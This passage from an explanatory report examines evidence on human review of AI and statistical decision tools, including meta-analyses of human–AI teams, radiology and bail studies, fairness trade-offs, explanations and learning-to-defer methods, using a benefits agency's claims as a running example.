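Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combination performed 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people or AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

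| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of person and AI (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 |

Nearly all the decisions in this report are choices among fixed options, such as clearing a claim or investigating it, so the losses are more relevant than the gains. The last two rows fit the arithmetic above. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, while people were 55% accurate alone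 and 69% accurate with its help. The AI was also 73% accurate at identifying birds, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with its help.

The comparison is slightly biased against the teams, because each team is measured against whichever member scored better in the experiment, and that member may have scored better partly by chance. I don't expect this to explain a gap of half a standard deviation.

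The experiments also vary enormously, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. As before, people and AI together did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had measured how the AI performed alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

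Experiments that gave the person and the AI different parts of a task had better results in the 2026 analysis. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that fixed such a split in advance. Both analyses compare different experiments, so something else about the ones that divided tasks could explain the difference.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most participants had no chance to learn when to rely on the AI. They found that only ten of the 74 papers behind that result included conditions in which participants learnt the right answer after each case. When participants got explanations from the AI but no such feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate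 was +0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments had randomly assigned whether participants got feedback.

If feedback does matter this much, the lack of it in many high-stakes decisions is a problem. A caseworker who clears a flagged claim may never find out whether it was wrong, and a judge can't learn whether a detained defendant would have come back to court.

In some settings, people and tools together do decide better than either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with advice from a language model outperformed both people without it and the model alone, by about 10% over the stronger of the two. All three arrangements also included recommendations from a conventional stock-control algorithm. The decisions concerned goods, so nobody had to weigh a claimant's account or decide what a person was owed.

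### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, examined experts' errors more closely. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays and varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. They scored the answers against the combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

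The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's predictions with the radiologists' own was more accurate than the AI alone, so the radiologists' predictions added useful information. Yet showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while showing them the clinical history reduced their error by 4%.

They hadn't ignored the AI, since their estimates moved about 18% closer to its predictions. The advice helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist revises an estimate:

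log-odds after advice = *b* × *A* + *d* × *R*

*R* is the log-odds of disease from the radiologist's own reading, and *A* is the strength of the evidence in the AI's prediction. A perfect reasoner would set both weights, *b* and *d*, to 1 and count in *A* only what the prediction added to the reading. The radiologists gave about the right weight to their own reading but too little to the AI's evidence, which Agarwal and colleagues call "automation neglect". They also treated the prediction as independent of their reading, although both came from the same image.

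If radiologists had only given the AI's advice too little weight (automation neglect), it would have been less useful but would still have moved their estimates in the right direction. Double counting can make the advice harmful. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and correctly dismisses it. The AI gives a 40% chance of disease, largely because of the same shadow. The radiologist treats this as independent evidence and raises an estimate that was more accurate before.

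The data fit this account fairly well. In the quarter of assessments where the model predicted that the advice would help, the advice moved estimates 0.095 closer to the specialists' verdict on a scale from 0 to 1. It moved them 0.042 further away in the 22.5% where the model predicted harm, and 0.032 further away in the remaining half, where the prediction was ambiguous. Across all assessments, these effects roughly cancel out.

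The doctors in the previous section followed bad advice, while these radiologists gave good advice too little weight. Neither group showed *appropriate reliance*, which means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An agency that measures only how often its staff agree with a tool can't detect either problem.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Reviewers sometimes have to stop a tool from discriminating. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported that human overseers were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not its designers had programmed it for fairness. They did not follow either kind of AI very much, and an earlier notice from the EU Policy Lab (2024) had reported that overseers largely ignored the advice.

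*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the full study, and their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, sets out the design. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers and played a game that tested whether they would repay a loan. The researchers then trained a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality, and a "fair" one, which did not, to predict the results. Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs drawn from these people, using the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

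Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. The researchers call this *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias.

The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals without AI favoured women. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women and Italians. A biased tool can still affect outcomes when people rarely agree with it, because small effects add up if they go the same way in every decision. The Policy Lab is correct that the fair AI reduced gender bias, which in this case was bias against men.

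The professionals' own preferences mattered about equally in all three groups, so having an AI didn't change their influence. The setting was artificial because recruiters don't normally hire people based on a prediction of how many sums they can do in five minutes. Participants in a University of Washington experiment seem to have followed the AI more closely. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that their hiring choices mirrored the AI's bias.

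### Judges and risk scores

After Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory before bail decisions, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, according to a study by Megan Stevenson described in The Intercept (2020). By early 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared as judges returned to their earlier habits. The economist Alex Albright, who also studied Kentucky, found that judges overrode recommendations to release defendants without money bail more often for Black defendants than for white defendants at the same moderate risk level.

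In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the use of risk scores in Virginia sentencing. Judges responded to the scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, and the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. In a 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac also reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

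Judges who departed from the tool's recommendations were not necessarily making mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac simulated strict adherence to the recommendations and found that it would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened sentences for young people. Youth predicts reoffending, yet many judges regard it as a reason for leniency. A judge who departs from the score for that reason is pursuing a different aim from the one the tool was designed for, and measuring predictive accuracy can't settle which aim is right.

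The best causal evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received a risk assessment in some cases and not in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) reports preliminary data showing little overall effect on the judge's decisions. There were hints that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

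Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, later used the trial to test whether the assessment made the judge's decisions more accurate, and found that it did not. They counted a decision as correct if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would otherwise have offended or missed court, or did not impose it on someone who would have done neither. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done after release. But random assignment makes the share of people who would offend or miss court if released about equal in the two groups, so the researchers could calculate the difference in error rates from the people the judge released.

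Dyevre (2026) reviewed this literature in *Man and machine* and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Averages may hide a lot of variation between judges. *Judging Risk* reports that use of the tools varies widely and attitudes toward them are divided. Judges interviewed in four large US courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) cited scores selectively to justify harsher sanctions.

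### Child-welfare screeners who caught errors

Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found a more encouraging case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Unknown to the screeners, a technical fault had caused the system to miscalculate some of its inputs, so some of the scores they saw were wrong. The screeners had begun to take the scores into account, but they were less likely to follow the miscalculated ones, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

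The screeners had information that participants in most experiments lack. They had heard the caller's allegation, which the model did not use, and could look up the family's records. A score that contradicted those records might have looked odd to them. A doctor given a short written case with a plausible but wrong diagnosis has much less to check the diagnosis against.

The two kinds of study also define error differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from the model's intended output, but an intended score can also be wrong about a child. Their study therefore supports human review as protection against malfunctions. It is weaker evidence that screeners can improve on a properly working model, which is closer to what the Wisconsin trial tested.

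### A screening programme built around the tool

The studies above mostly added a tool to an existing job, while the Swedish MASAI trial tested a different way of organising the job. In the control arm, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Swedish breast screening. In the other arm, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

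The trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women. Its main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and include those that screening missed. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026, reporting 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the standard-reading arm. The ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so screening with AI was no worse by the trial's standard but not demonstrably better on this outcome. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI arm and 73.8% in the standard arm, with a specificity of 98.5% in both. Radiologists did about 44% fewer readings in the AI arm.

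The trial provides much stronger evidence than an accuracy figure for the AI, because the researchers randomised the whole arrangement and followed the patients for two years. It doesn't establish that radiologists and the AI together do better than either alone, since no group had the AI alone. It also can't separate the effect of redistributing the radiologists' attention from the effect of the marks on the images. Some of the additional cancers detected might never have caused harm, a general difficulty with more sensitive screening. A hospital that bought the same AI but kept its old reading arrangements couldn't assume it would get the same results.

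### The case for removing the reviewer

If a tool is more accurate than a person, and more accurate than the person with the tool, then keeping the person causes avoidable errors. For a patient with a missed cancer or a family with a wrongly suspended benefit, those errors are serious. Price, one of the three law professors behind the MABA-MABA trap, has argued that physicians will often fail to improve on medical AI. (Crootof and Kaminski are more sceptical of automation, and the three take no joint position on it.)

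Studies of language models have strengthened the argument. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with conventional resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a second trial, published in 2025, Goh and colleagues gave 92 physicians cases about managing patients' care. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, to about the level of GPT-4 alone. The physicians in the dermatology study described earlier also improved with a language model's help but still made more errors than the model.

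GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are much stronger. The other tools in this section are mostly older or simpler. Agarwal and colleagues used an image classifier published in 2019, and they caution that their conclusions may not apply to generative AI. The hiring study used small statistical models trained on 528 people, and the Wisconsin risk assessment is a points formula.

A better tool also leaves the reviewer less to add. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its tool with one that gets 95 of the 100 claims right, and the caseworker is also wrong on 3 of the other 5. Even perfect judgement about whether to believe the tool or the caseworker would then add only two correct decisions, compared with ten with the old tool.

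Full automation would not improve every decision. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that replacing the Wisconsin judge with the risk score, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions less accurate. A newer language model might do better, but no model can use information it isn't given, and whether a defendant returns to court depends partly on what happens after the decision. Written medical cases are unusually favourable to a model because someone has already examined the patient and written down what matters.

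Even where the tool is better on average, the person may be better on an identifiable group of cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction and assuming a radiologist's time costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly everything alone. If it costs a great deal, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read everything unaided, the most accurate division would reduce errors and save $4.90 per patient.

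Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes a commentary in which Topol and Rajpurkar made a similar proposal. Rajpurkar also worked on the X-ray experiment, so the proposal and the experiment are not independent. The proposal does fit the meta-analyses, in which divided tasks tended to go better. I think the evidence supports dividing the work more than it supports full automation as an alternative to routine review.

 

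Dividing the cases has its own risk. If the tool malfunctions, as the one in Allegheny County did, nobody will notice an odd score in the cases it decides alone. An agency would have to send a random sample of those cases to people and compare the results.

### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Some reasons for keeping a person involved would still apply if the tool were proven more accurate. Crootof and colleagues point out that a regulator may want a person involved regardless of performance, or even if performance suffers somewhat, for instance to protect the dignity of the people affected or to have someone who answers for the decision. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, similarly connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as with correcting bias.

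These reasons call for different arrangements. If a claimant is owed a hearing, the agency needs someone who will listen before it suspends payment and who has the power to act on what the claimant says. A caseworker who checks 500 files a month without hearing from the claimant does nothing for that claimant's dignity, however accurate the checks are. If the aim is accountability, it may be better to hold responsible the person who chose the tool and set its threshold than the caseworker.

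Evidence about accuracy can't refute an argument for human review based on dignity, but it can show how many more mistakes that review would cause. In the earlier example of a tool with a 5% error rate, human review raises the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 585 in every 10,000. A legislature could still decide that having a human make the decision justifies 85 additional mistakes. It would then have to defend the requirement to the people harmed by those mistakes, and it could not justify it as a way to prevent errors.

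## What technical measures can repair, and where they stop

People are usually better off when a tool makes fewer mistakes, even if its reviewer is poor. The reviewer in the earlier worked example left 14.4% of decisions wrong with a tool that was wrong 20% of the time, but only 5.85% with one that was wrong 5% of the time. If the reviewer became so complacent with the better tool that they caught no errors, but still wrongly changed 3% of its correct outputs, the final error rate would be 7.85%, still far below 14.4%. The agency gets most of this improvement without hiring or retraining anybody.

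Technical measures are also easier to check than most organisational ones. An engineer can specify what a corrected score should do, test it on last year's claims before it affects any household, and install it in every office at once. An auditor can then rerun the test. Nobody can rerun caseworkers' judgement on 10,000 old files, and that judgement varies between offices and from day to day.

### Formulas against experts

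The case for statistical prediction is older than AI. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) traces it to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who in the 1920s scored Illinois prisoners by giving them one point for each favourable factor they had, out of 21. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. His scores predicted parole violations better than one prison psychiatrist and parole successes better than another, and did at least as well as the psychiatrists in the other comparisons.

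The psychologist Paul Meehl collected comparisons between formulas and experts in a 1954 book and concluded that the formulas were almost never worse. Two later meta-analyses support this conclusion. In the larger, by William Grove and colleagues, the formula was clearly better in 46% of 136 comparisons, the two were about equal in 48%, and the expert was clearly better in under 6%. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) also found that risk assessment tools predicted reoffending better than unstructured judgement across different populations and settings.

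Recht argues that this result follows almost by definition from how researchers score the contest. Suppose that 100 past claims look identical in the agency's records and that 30 of them were wrong. A formula that calls all such claims correct will be right 70 times in 100. An expert who knows only what is in the records and calls 20 of the claims wrong can expect to be right about 6 of those 20 and 56 of the other 80, or 62 in all. Experience doesn't help the expert, because the records don't distinguish the 30 wrong claims from the other 70.

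The argument assumes a short list of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, a future that resembles the past, a score that counts only the average, and an expert with no further information. According to *Personality Measurement Clinstix*, a set of lecture notes on Grove's analysis, the one consistent feature of the eight studies in which experts beat the formula was that the experts had more data. But letting experts conduct interviews increased the formula's lead, so extra information doesn't always help the expert.

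Formulas don't always outperform experts. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that such rules were rarely superior to doctors' judgement, and usually traded fewer missed diagnoses for more false alarms, or the reverse. A formula that does outperform an expert may still not be good enough to use. Scimex's *AI tools fall short in predicting suicide, study finds* (2025) describes an analysis of 53 studies that found machine learning too inaccurate for screening or for choosing which patients to help first.

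### From better predictions to better decisions

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made the best-known modern case for algorithms in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a model on New York City arrests to predict which defendants would miss court, then simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk. The simulated policy reduced missed appearances by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed appearances.

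Kleinberg and colleagues could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they relied partly on differences between judges, who received cases more or less at random. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had the model "jail" the riskiest until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate, and compared the outcomes. The method assumes that lenient and strict judges are about equally good at noticing things that the data omit.

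Later critics have mostly accepted that the model ranked risk well but questioned what follows from that. Judges may care about things other than missed appearances, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledged. The simulation replaced the judge's ranking, whereas real courts give judges a score as advice, which has had modest effects at most. The averages also include a minority of skilled judges. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but 10% did better. Courts also rarely use anything like Kleinberg's model. Dyevre notes that most risk tools in use are simple points formulas, and that the evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods is mixed.

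The strongest evidence from a working public agency comes from Switzerland. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,000 refugee cases that the migration authority placed in cantons between 2020 and 2023. For half of the cases, an algorithm recommended the canton expected to produce the most employment overall, within fixed quotas. Placement officers had the final say but didn't know which recommendations came from the algorithm. Over three years, adults in the control group worked in 22.3% of months. The share was 2.2 percentage points higher in the algorithm's group (confidence interval 0.05 to 4.33).

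The control group's recommendations were random draws within the same quotas, so the trial does not show that the algorithm outperformed the officers' own judgement. Officers also rarely departed from the recommendations. The effect was indistinguishable from zero for people placed in 2020 and 2021, when a model trained on pre-pandemic data was predicting employment in a disrupted labour market, and clearly positive for those placed later. The trial still shows, as simulations can't, that better predictions can improve people's outcomes when an organisation acts on them.

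### Calibration, and fairness measures that conflict

Recalibration uses the known outcomes of past cases to correct a tool's scores. In the earlier example, the engineer would relabel a score of 0.3 as 0.1. This takes little effort, but it doesn't change how the tool ranks cases, so it can't improve a weak ranking. In a review that Dyevre cites, six pretrial tools had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to fail than to one who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Very few studies of such tools reported calibration, which makes it hard to know whether the percentages that judges see match actual failure rates.

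Recalibration also needs outcomes. A benefits agency that investigates only flagged claims learns the truth about those and little about the rest.

Fairness measures require outcome data for each group, and they have another problem. Suppose the single parents in the earlier example also filed 120 of the month's 200 wrong claims.

| | Single parents | Everybody else |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 3,000 | 6,800 |
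| Correct claims flagged | 210 | 140 |
| Wrong claims | 120 | 80 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Share of wrong claims caught | 75% | 75% |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 30% |
| Share of correct claims flagged | 7% | 2% |

The tool catches the same share of wrong claims in both groups, and a flag means the same thing whoever receives it. Yet a single parent who has done nothing wrong is more than three times as likely to lose several weeks of income. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why this happens. Let *p* be the share of a group's claims that are wrong, *v* the share of its flags that are right, and *t* the share of its wrong claims that the tool catches. Then

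share of correct claims flagged = *t* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If a tool catches the same share of true cases in two groups (*t*) and the same share of its flags are correct (*v*), but the groups' base rates (*p*) differ, then its false positive rates must also differ, unless it makes no wrong flags or catches nothing. Kleinberg and two colleagues proved a related result for calibrated scores. The problem had surfaced in a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that US courts use, in which both sides could be right. The news organisation ProPublica objected that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones, and the vendor replied that a high score meant about the same for both groups.

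The agency could equalise the last row by lowering the threshold for everybody else until the tool flagged 7% of their correct claims too. That would wrongly flag another 336 households a month without helping single parents. It could instead raise the threshold for single parents, which would spare up to about 150 households but miss more wrong claims. Better data on single parents' incomes might reduce the gap with fewer added errors. Removing a sensitive input may not reduce it, since Dyevre cites evidence that risk tools that ignore gender can overestimate women's risk of reoffending.

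A fairness measure can show who bears the tool's errors, but people still have to decide how those errors should be distributed. The figure of 120 may also be unreliable, because if the agency had investigated single parents more often, it would have found more of their mistakes. Much of the harm comes from the rule that suspends payment during an investigation. Without that rule, the gap between 7% and 2% would still affect who gets investigated, but an investigation would no longer cut off the money people need for rent.

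### Explanations

An explanation gives some account of why a tool produced its output in a particular case, such as a list of the inputs that mattered most, a heatmap over an image or, from a language model, a paragraph of reasons. Designers expected that reviewers who saw the reasons would spot the bad ones. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, describe how the field built its methods on this assumption before user studies showed that explanations can increase over-reliance and make decisions worse. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

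Language models write much more readable explanations, but these don't seem to make people's decisions more accurate. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy was about the same with and without explanations. People followed the AI's predictions more often when they came with a neutral explanation, and an exploratory analysis suggests that this was true of both right and wrong predictions.

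Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the effect of explanations depends on the task. They gave 27 people visual puzzles and revealed the AI's help in stages. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer. It stayed at about that level (48.8%) when they then saw an explanation, although their confidence went up. In another experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from a law school admissions test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers scored 48.5% and corrected 27.5% of its errors. Those who also saw a language model's explanations scored 72.5%, better than the AI itself, and corrected 47.5% of its errors.

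The result on logic questions needs repeating because each group had only 20 people, but there is a plausible reason for it. A reader can check an argument about a logic question line by line because everything needed is on the page, whereas a paragraph about why a student will probably fail offers nothing to check. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have argued that an explanation helps to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify. For the caseworker, "the form lists £400 and the March payslip shows £1,400" is a useful explanation if the payslip is in the file and there is time to open it, but "this claim resembles past cases of error" is not.

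The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, described earlier, shows why checkable evidence can still mislead. When most of the physicians who rated an answer's citations thought at least one supported it, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they thought none did. Physicians therefore had good reason to give weight to citations, but doing so misled them when a source seemed to support a wrong answer.

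Developers can also train models to write explanations that help people judge correctly. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, collected 21,263 judgements from volunteers about whether a text was written by a person or an AI. With ordinary explanations from leading models, the volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely above chance. The researchers trained a simulator to predict how people respond to an explanation, then trained a language model to write explanations that led the simulated people to the right answer. Real people who read these explanations were right 63.8% of the time, 8 to 13 percentage points more than with the alternatives. The gain was similar in a second task, guessing a politician's party from a speech.

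This is a promising method, but 63.8% is still poor, and language models are good at detecting AI text by themselves. The volunteers saw only hints about what to look for, so showing them the model's answer might have worked better. The training also requires thousands of cases with known right answers, which an agency may not have.

### Confidence, and deciding first

A tool can display its confidence, which is its own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. If the estimate is well calibrated, the reviewer can spend more time on the doubtful cases. The results are mixed. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, people who saw probabilities had the highest accuracy on the visual puzzles (60.5%), but the difference was not statistically significant. On the logic questions, they did no better than people who saw only the answer. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier work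 in which information about uncertainty improved decisions. The traffic-light trial with physicians also found a benefit, but its ratings came from other models.

*Cognitive forcing* makes the reviewer think before accepting an output, most simply by hiding the output until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs in 2021 and found that they reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. As Shu and colleagues point out, users gave the most helpful design the worst ratings, so an agency that picks its software by asking staff what they like could reject the version that helps most.

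Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can also make people resist good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional reading were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. In the visual puzzles, participants also answered first. They had heard that the AI was right about 76% of the time, yet seeing its answers raised their accuracy to only 49.8%. The more confident they had been, the less they changed their answers. Cognitive forcing therefore suits a tool whose errors do a lot of harm when people accept them, but it suits a very accurate tool less well, because most of the advice that people resist will be right. It also takes time, since a caseworker has to assess every file from scratch.

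### Sending chosen cases to a person

An engineer can also use the tool's confidence to decide who handles a case, without relying on the reviewer to interpret it. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods that train a tool to answer some cases and send the rest to a person. The training data consist of past cases, the right answers and the answers that the person gave. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the standard rule. For a case *x* with possible answers *y*, the tool defers if

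P(person is right | *x*) ≥ max P(*y* | *x*)

where the maximum is over the possible answers. The right-hand side is the tool's confidence in its best answer. The tool hands over a case when the person is at least as likely to be right about that kind of case, even if the person is worse on average. The rule treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but a designer can compare expected harms instead.

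Suppose an agency has 1,000 claims, 600 simple and 400 difficult. The tool is right on 95% of simple claims and 80% of difficult ones, while caseworkers are right on 90% and 88%, respectively. The rule assigns the simple claims to the tool and the difficult ones to caseworkers.

| | Simple claims right | Difficult claims right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 570 | 320 | 890 |
| Caseworkers alone | 540 | 352 | 892 |
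| Deferral as designed | 570 | 352 | 922 |
| Deferral after a cut in time per file | 570 | 280 | 850 |

In the last row, the agency has halved the time for each file, and the caseworkers' accuracy on difficult claims has fallen to 70%. The tool's estimate of their accuracy is still 88%, so it keeps sending them claims on which it is now more accurate than they are. The arrangement now performs worse than either the tool or the original caseworkers alone, although the code hasn't changed. The agency won't find out unless somebody checks a sample of the caseworkers' decisions.

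People's accuracy can change substantially over a working day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their system learns how a person's accuracy changes over a session and updates its estimate from recent results. When they tested it on the recorded answers of three people who had labelled images, it raised accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points over the standard method, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. It also did better on chest X-rays, but with a simulated radiologist whose fatigue the researchers had exaggerated. They have not tested it with working professionals.

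Feedback mattered little in these tests when people tired in the usual way, because the system had already learnt that pattern. It mattered more when their accuracy dropped unexpectedly, as happens when a manager halves the time per file. A system that rarely defers also has few chances to detect that a person has improved. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) notes that workload affects whether experts are available. Waiting three weeks for a caseworker to review a deferred claim may harm the household more than a quick but wrong decision that the agency can reverse.

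The records used to update the rule also track each caseworker's accuracy over time. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use these records to monitor staff, and want them used only for the deferral decision. No algorithm can enforce that restriction on an employer that owns the data.

### How much the person can change

None of these measures settles what the reviewer can do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies human-review arrangements on that basis, using the *oracle machine* from the theory of computation. This is an imaginary computer that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. The reviewer is the outside source here. A question counts as *real* only if different answers could lead to different results, and being able to stop the machine doesn't count.

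In *trivial monitoring*, the machine takes no real input from a person. An example is a supervisor "on" the loop who can only stop the tool's investigations. In *endpoint action*, the machine requests one real input at the end, and the person's answer is the result, as when the caseworker either clears a flagged claim or sends it to an investigator. In *involved interaction*, the person and the machine go back and forth with no fixed limit. The caseworker might correct a misread payslip, have the tool score the claim again and then question the new score. In computer science, the three correspond respectively to a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction.

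Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives the person the most chances to notice problems and supply missing facts. They accept that it also makes it harder to tell afterwards whose contribution caused a mistake. Their argument is formal and doesn't show that people use these chances well. Being able to change more also lets a person introduce more errors, and the earlier condition on *h* and *f* applies to every change. The classification is more useful for exposing weak arrangements, since an agency can't claim that its staff correct the tool's errors if they can only press "stop".

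They also sort the ways in which such arrangements fail into five types:

- The AI fails, for instance on an input that nobody expected.
- The workflow fails because the person has too little time, power or support.
- The interface fails because its output is incomplete or hard to understand.
- The person fails through fatigue, automation bias or lack of courage.
- Outside circumstances, such as unreasonable laws or expectations, cause the failure.

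Most of these appear in their account of the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, although the alarm there was not an AI system. The alarm sent the monitoring office a message that didn't say exactly where the fire was. The employee on duty was working alone on his third day in the job. A guard had to check the attic in person and went up the wrong building. The employee rang a manager, who didn't answer. French practice did not let the alarm call the fire brigade directly, and the brigade got its first call more than 30 minutes after the alarm. A more precise message would have repaired the interface and might have saved the cathedral's roof, but it would not have given a new employee the authority to call the brigade.

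Better models address the first type of failure, and explanations and displayed confidence address the third. Cognitive forcing and deferral are meant to work around the fourth. None of these measures gives the reviewer more time or power, or changes the law.

### Which benefits have replicated

Statistical prediction has by far the best record. For decades it has matched or beaten experts at predicting a few well-defined outcomes from recorded data, including reoffending, though not reliably at medical diagnosis. There is much less evidence that it improves people's lives, and any improvement depends on organisations acting on the predictions, as the Swiss placement officers did. Recalibration reliably corrects a misleading score as long as new cases resemble the old ones. Cognitive forcing has reduced over-reliance in more than one setting, but it has also led people to reject some good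 advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the research on explanations and reliance as conflicting, and the research on displayed confidence could be described the same way. Deferral works in simulations but has not yet been shown to work with professionals on the job.

Nearly all of these measures need staff to find out the right answers. The agency's tool misses 50 wrong claims among the 9,500 it doesn't flag, or about one in 190. A random check of 200 unflagged claims a month would find about one of them, which is far too few to show whether the tool is getting worse or misses more in one group than another. Checking 2,000 a month would find about ten, but at 17 minutes a file it would take four full-time caseworkers, and the agency in the example has one.

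## How workload, authority and blame shape human review

The agency's managers hired one caseworker. They also decide how many files that person must finish, whether clearing a flag needs a supervisor's approval, what each file contains and who is held responsible for mistakes. These choices limit what review can achieve, and neither the caseworker nor the tool's provider can change them.

### Time per case

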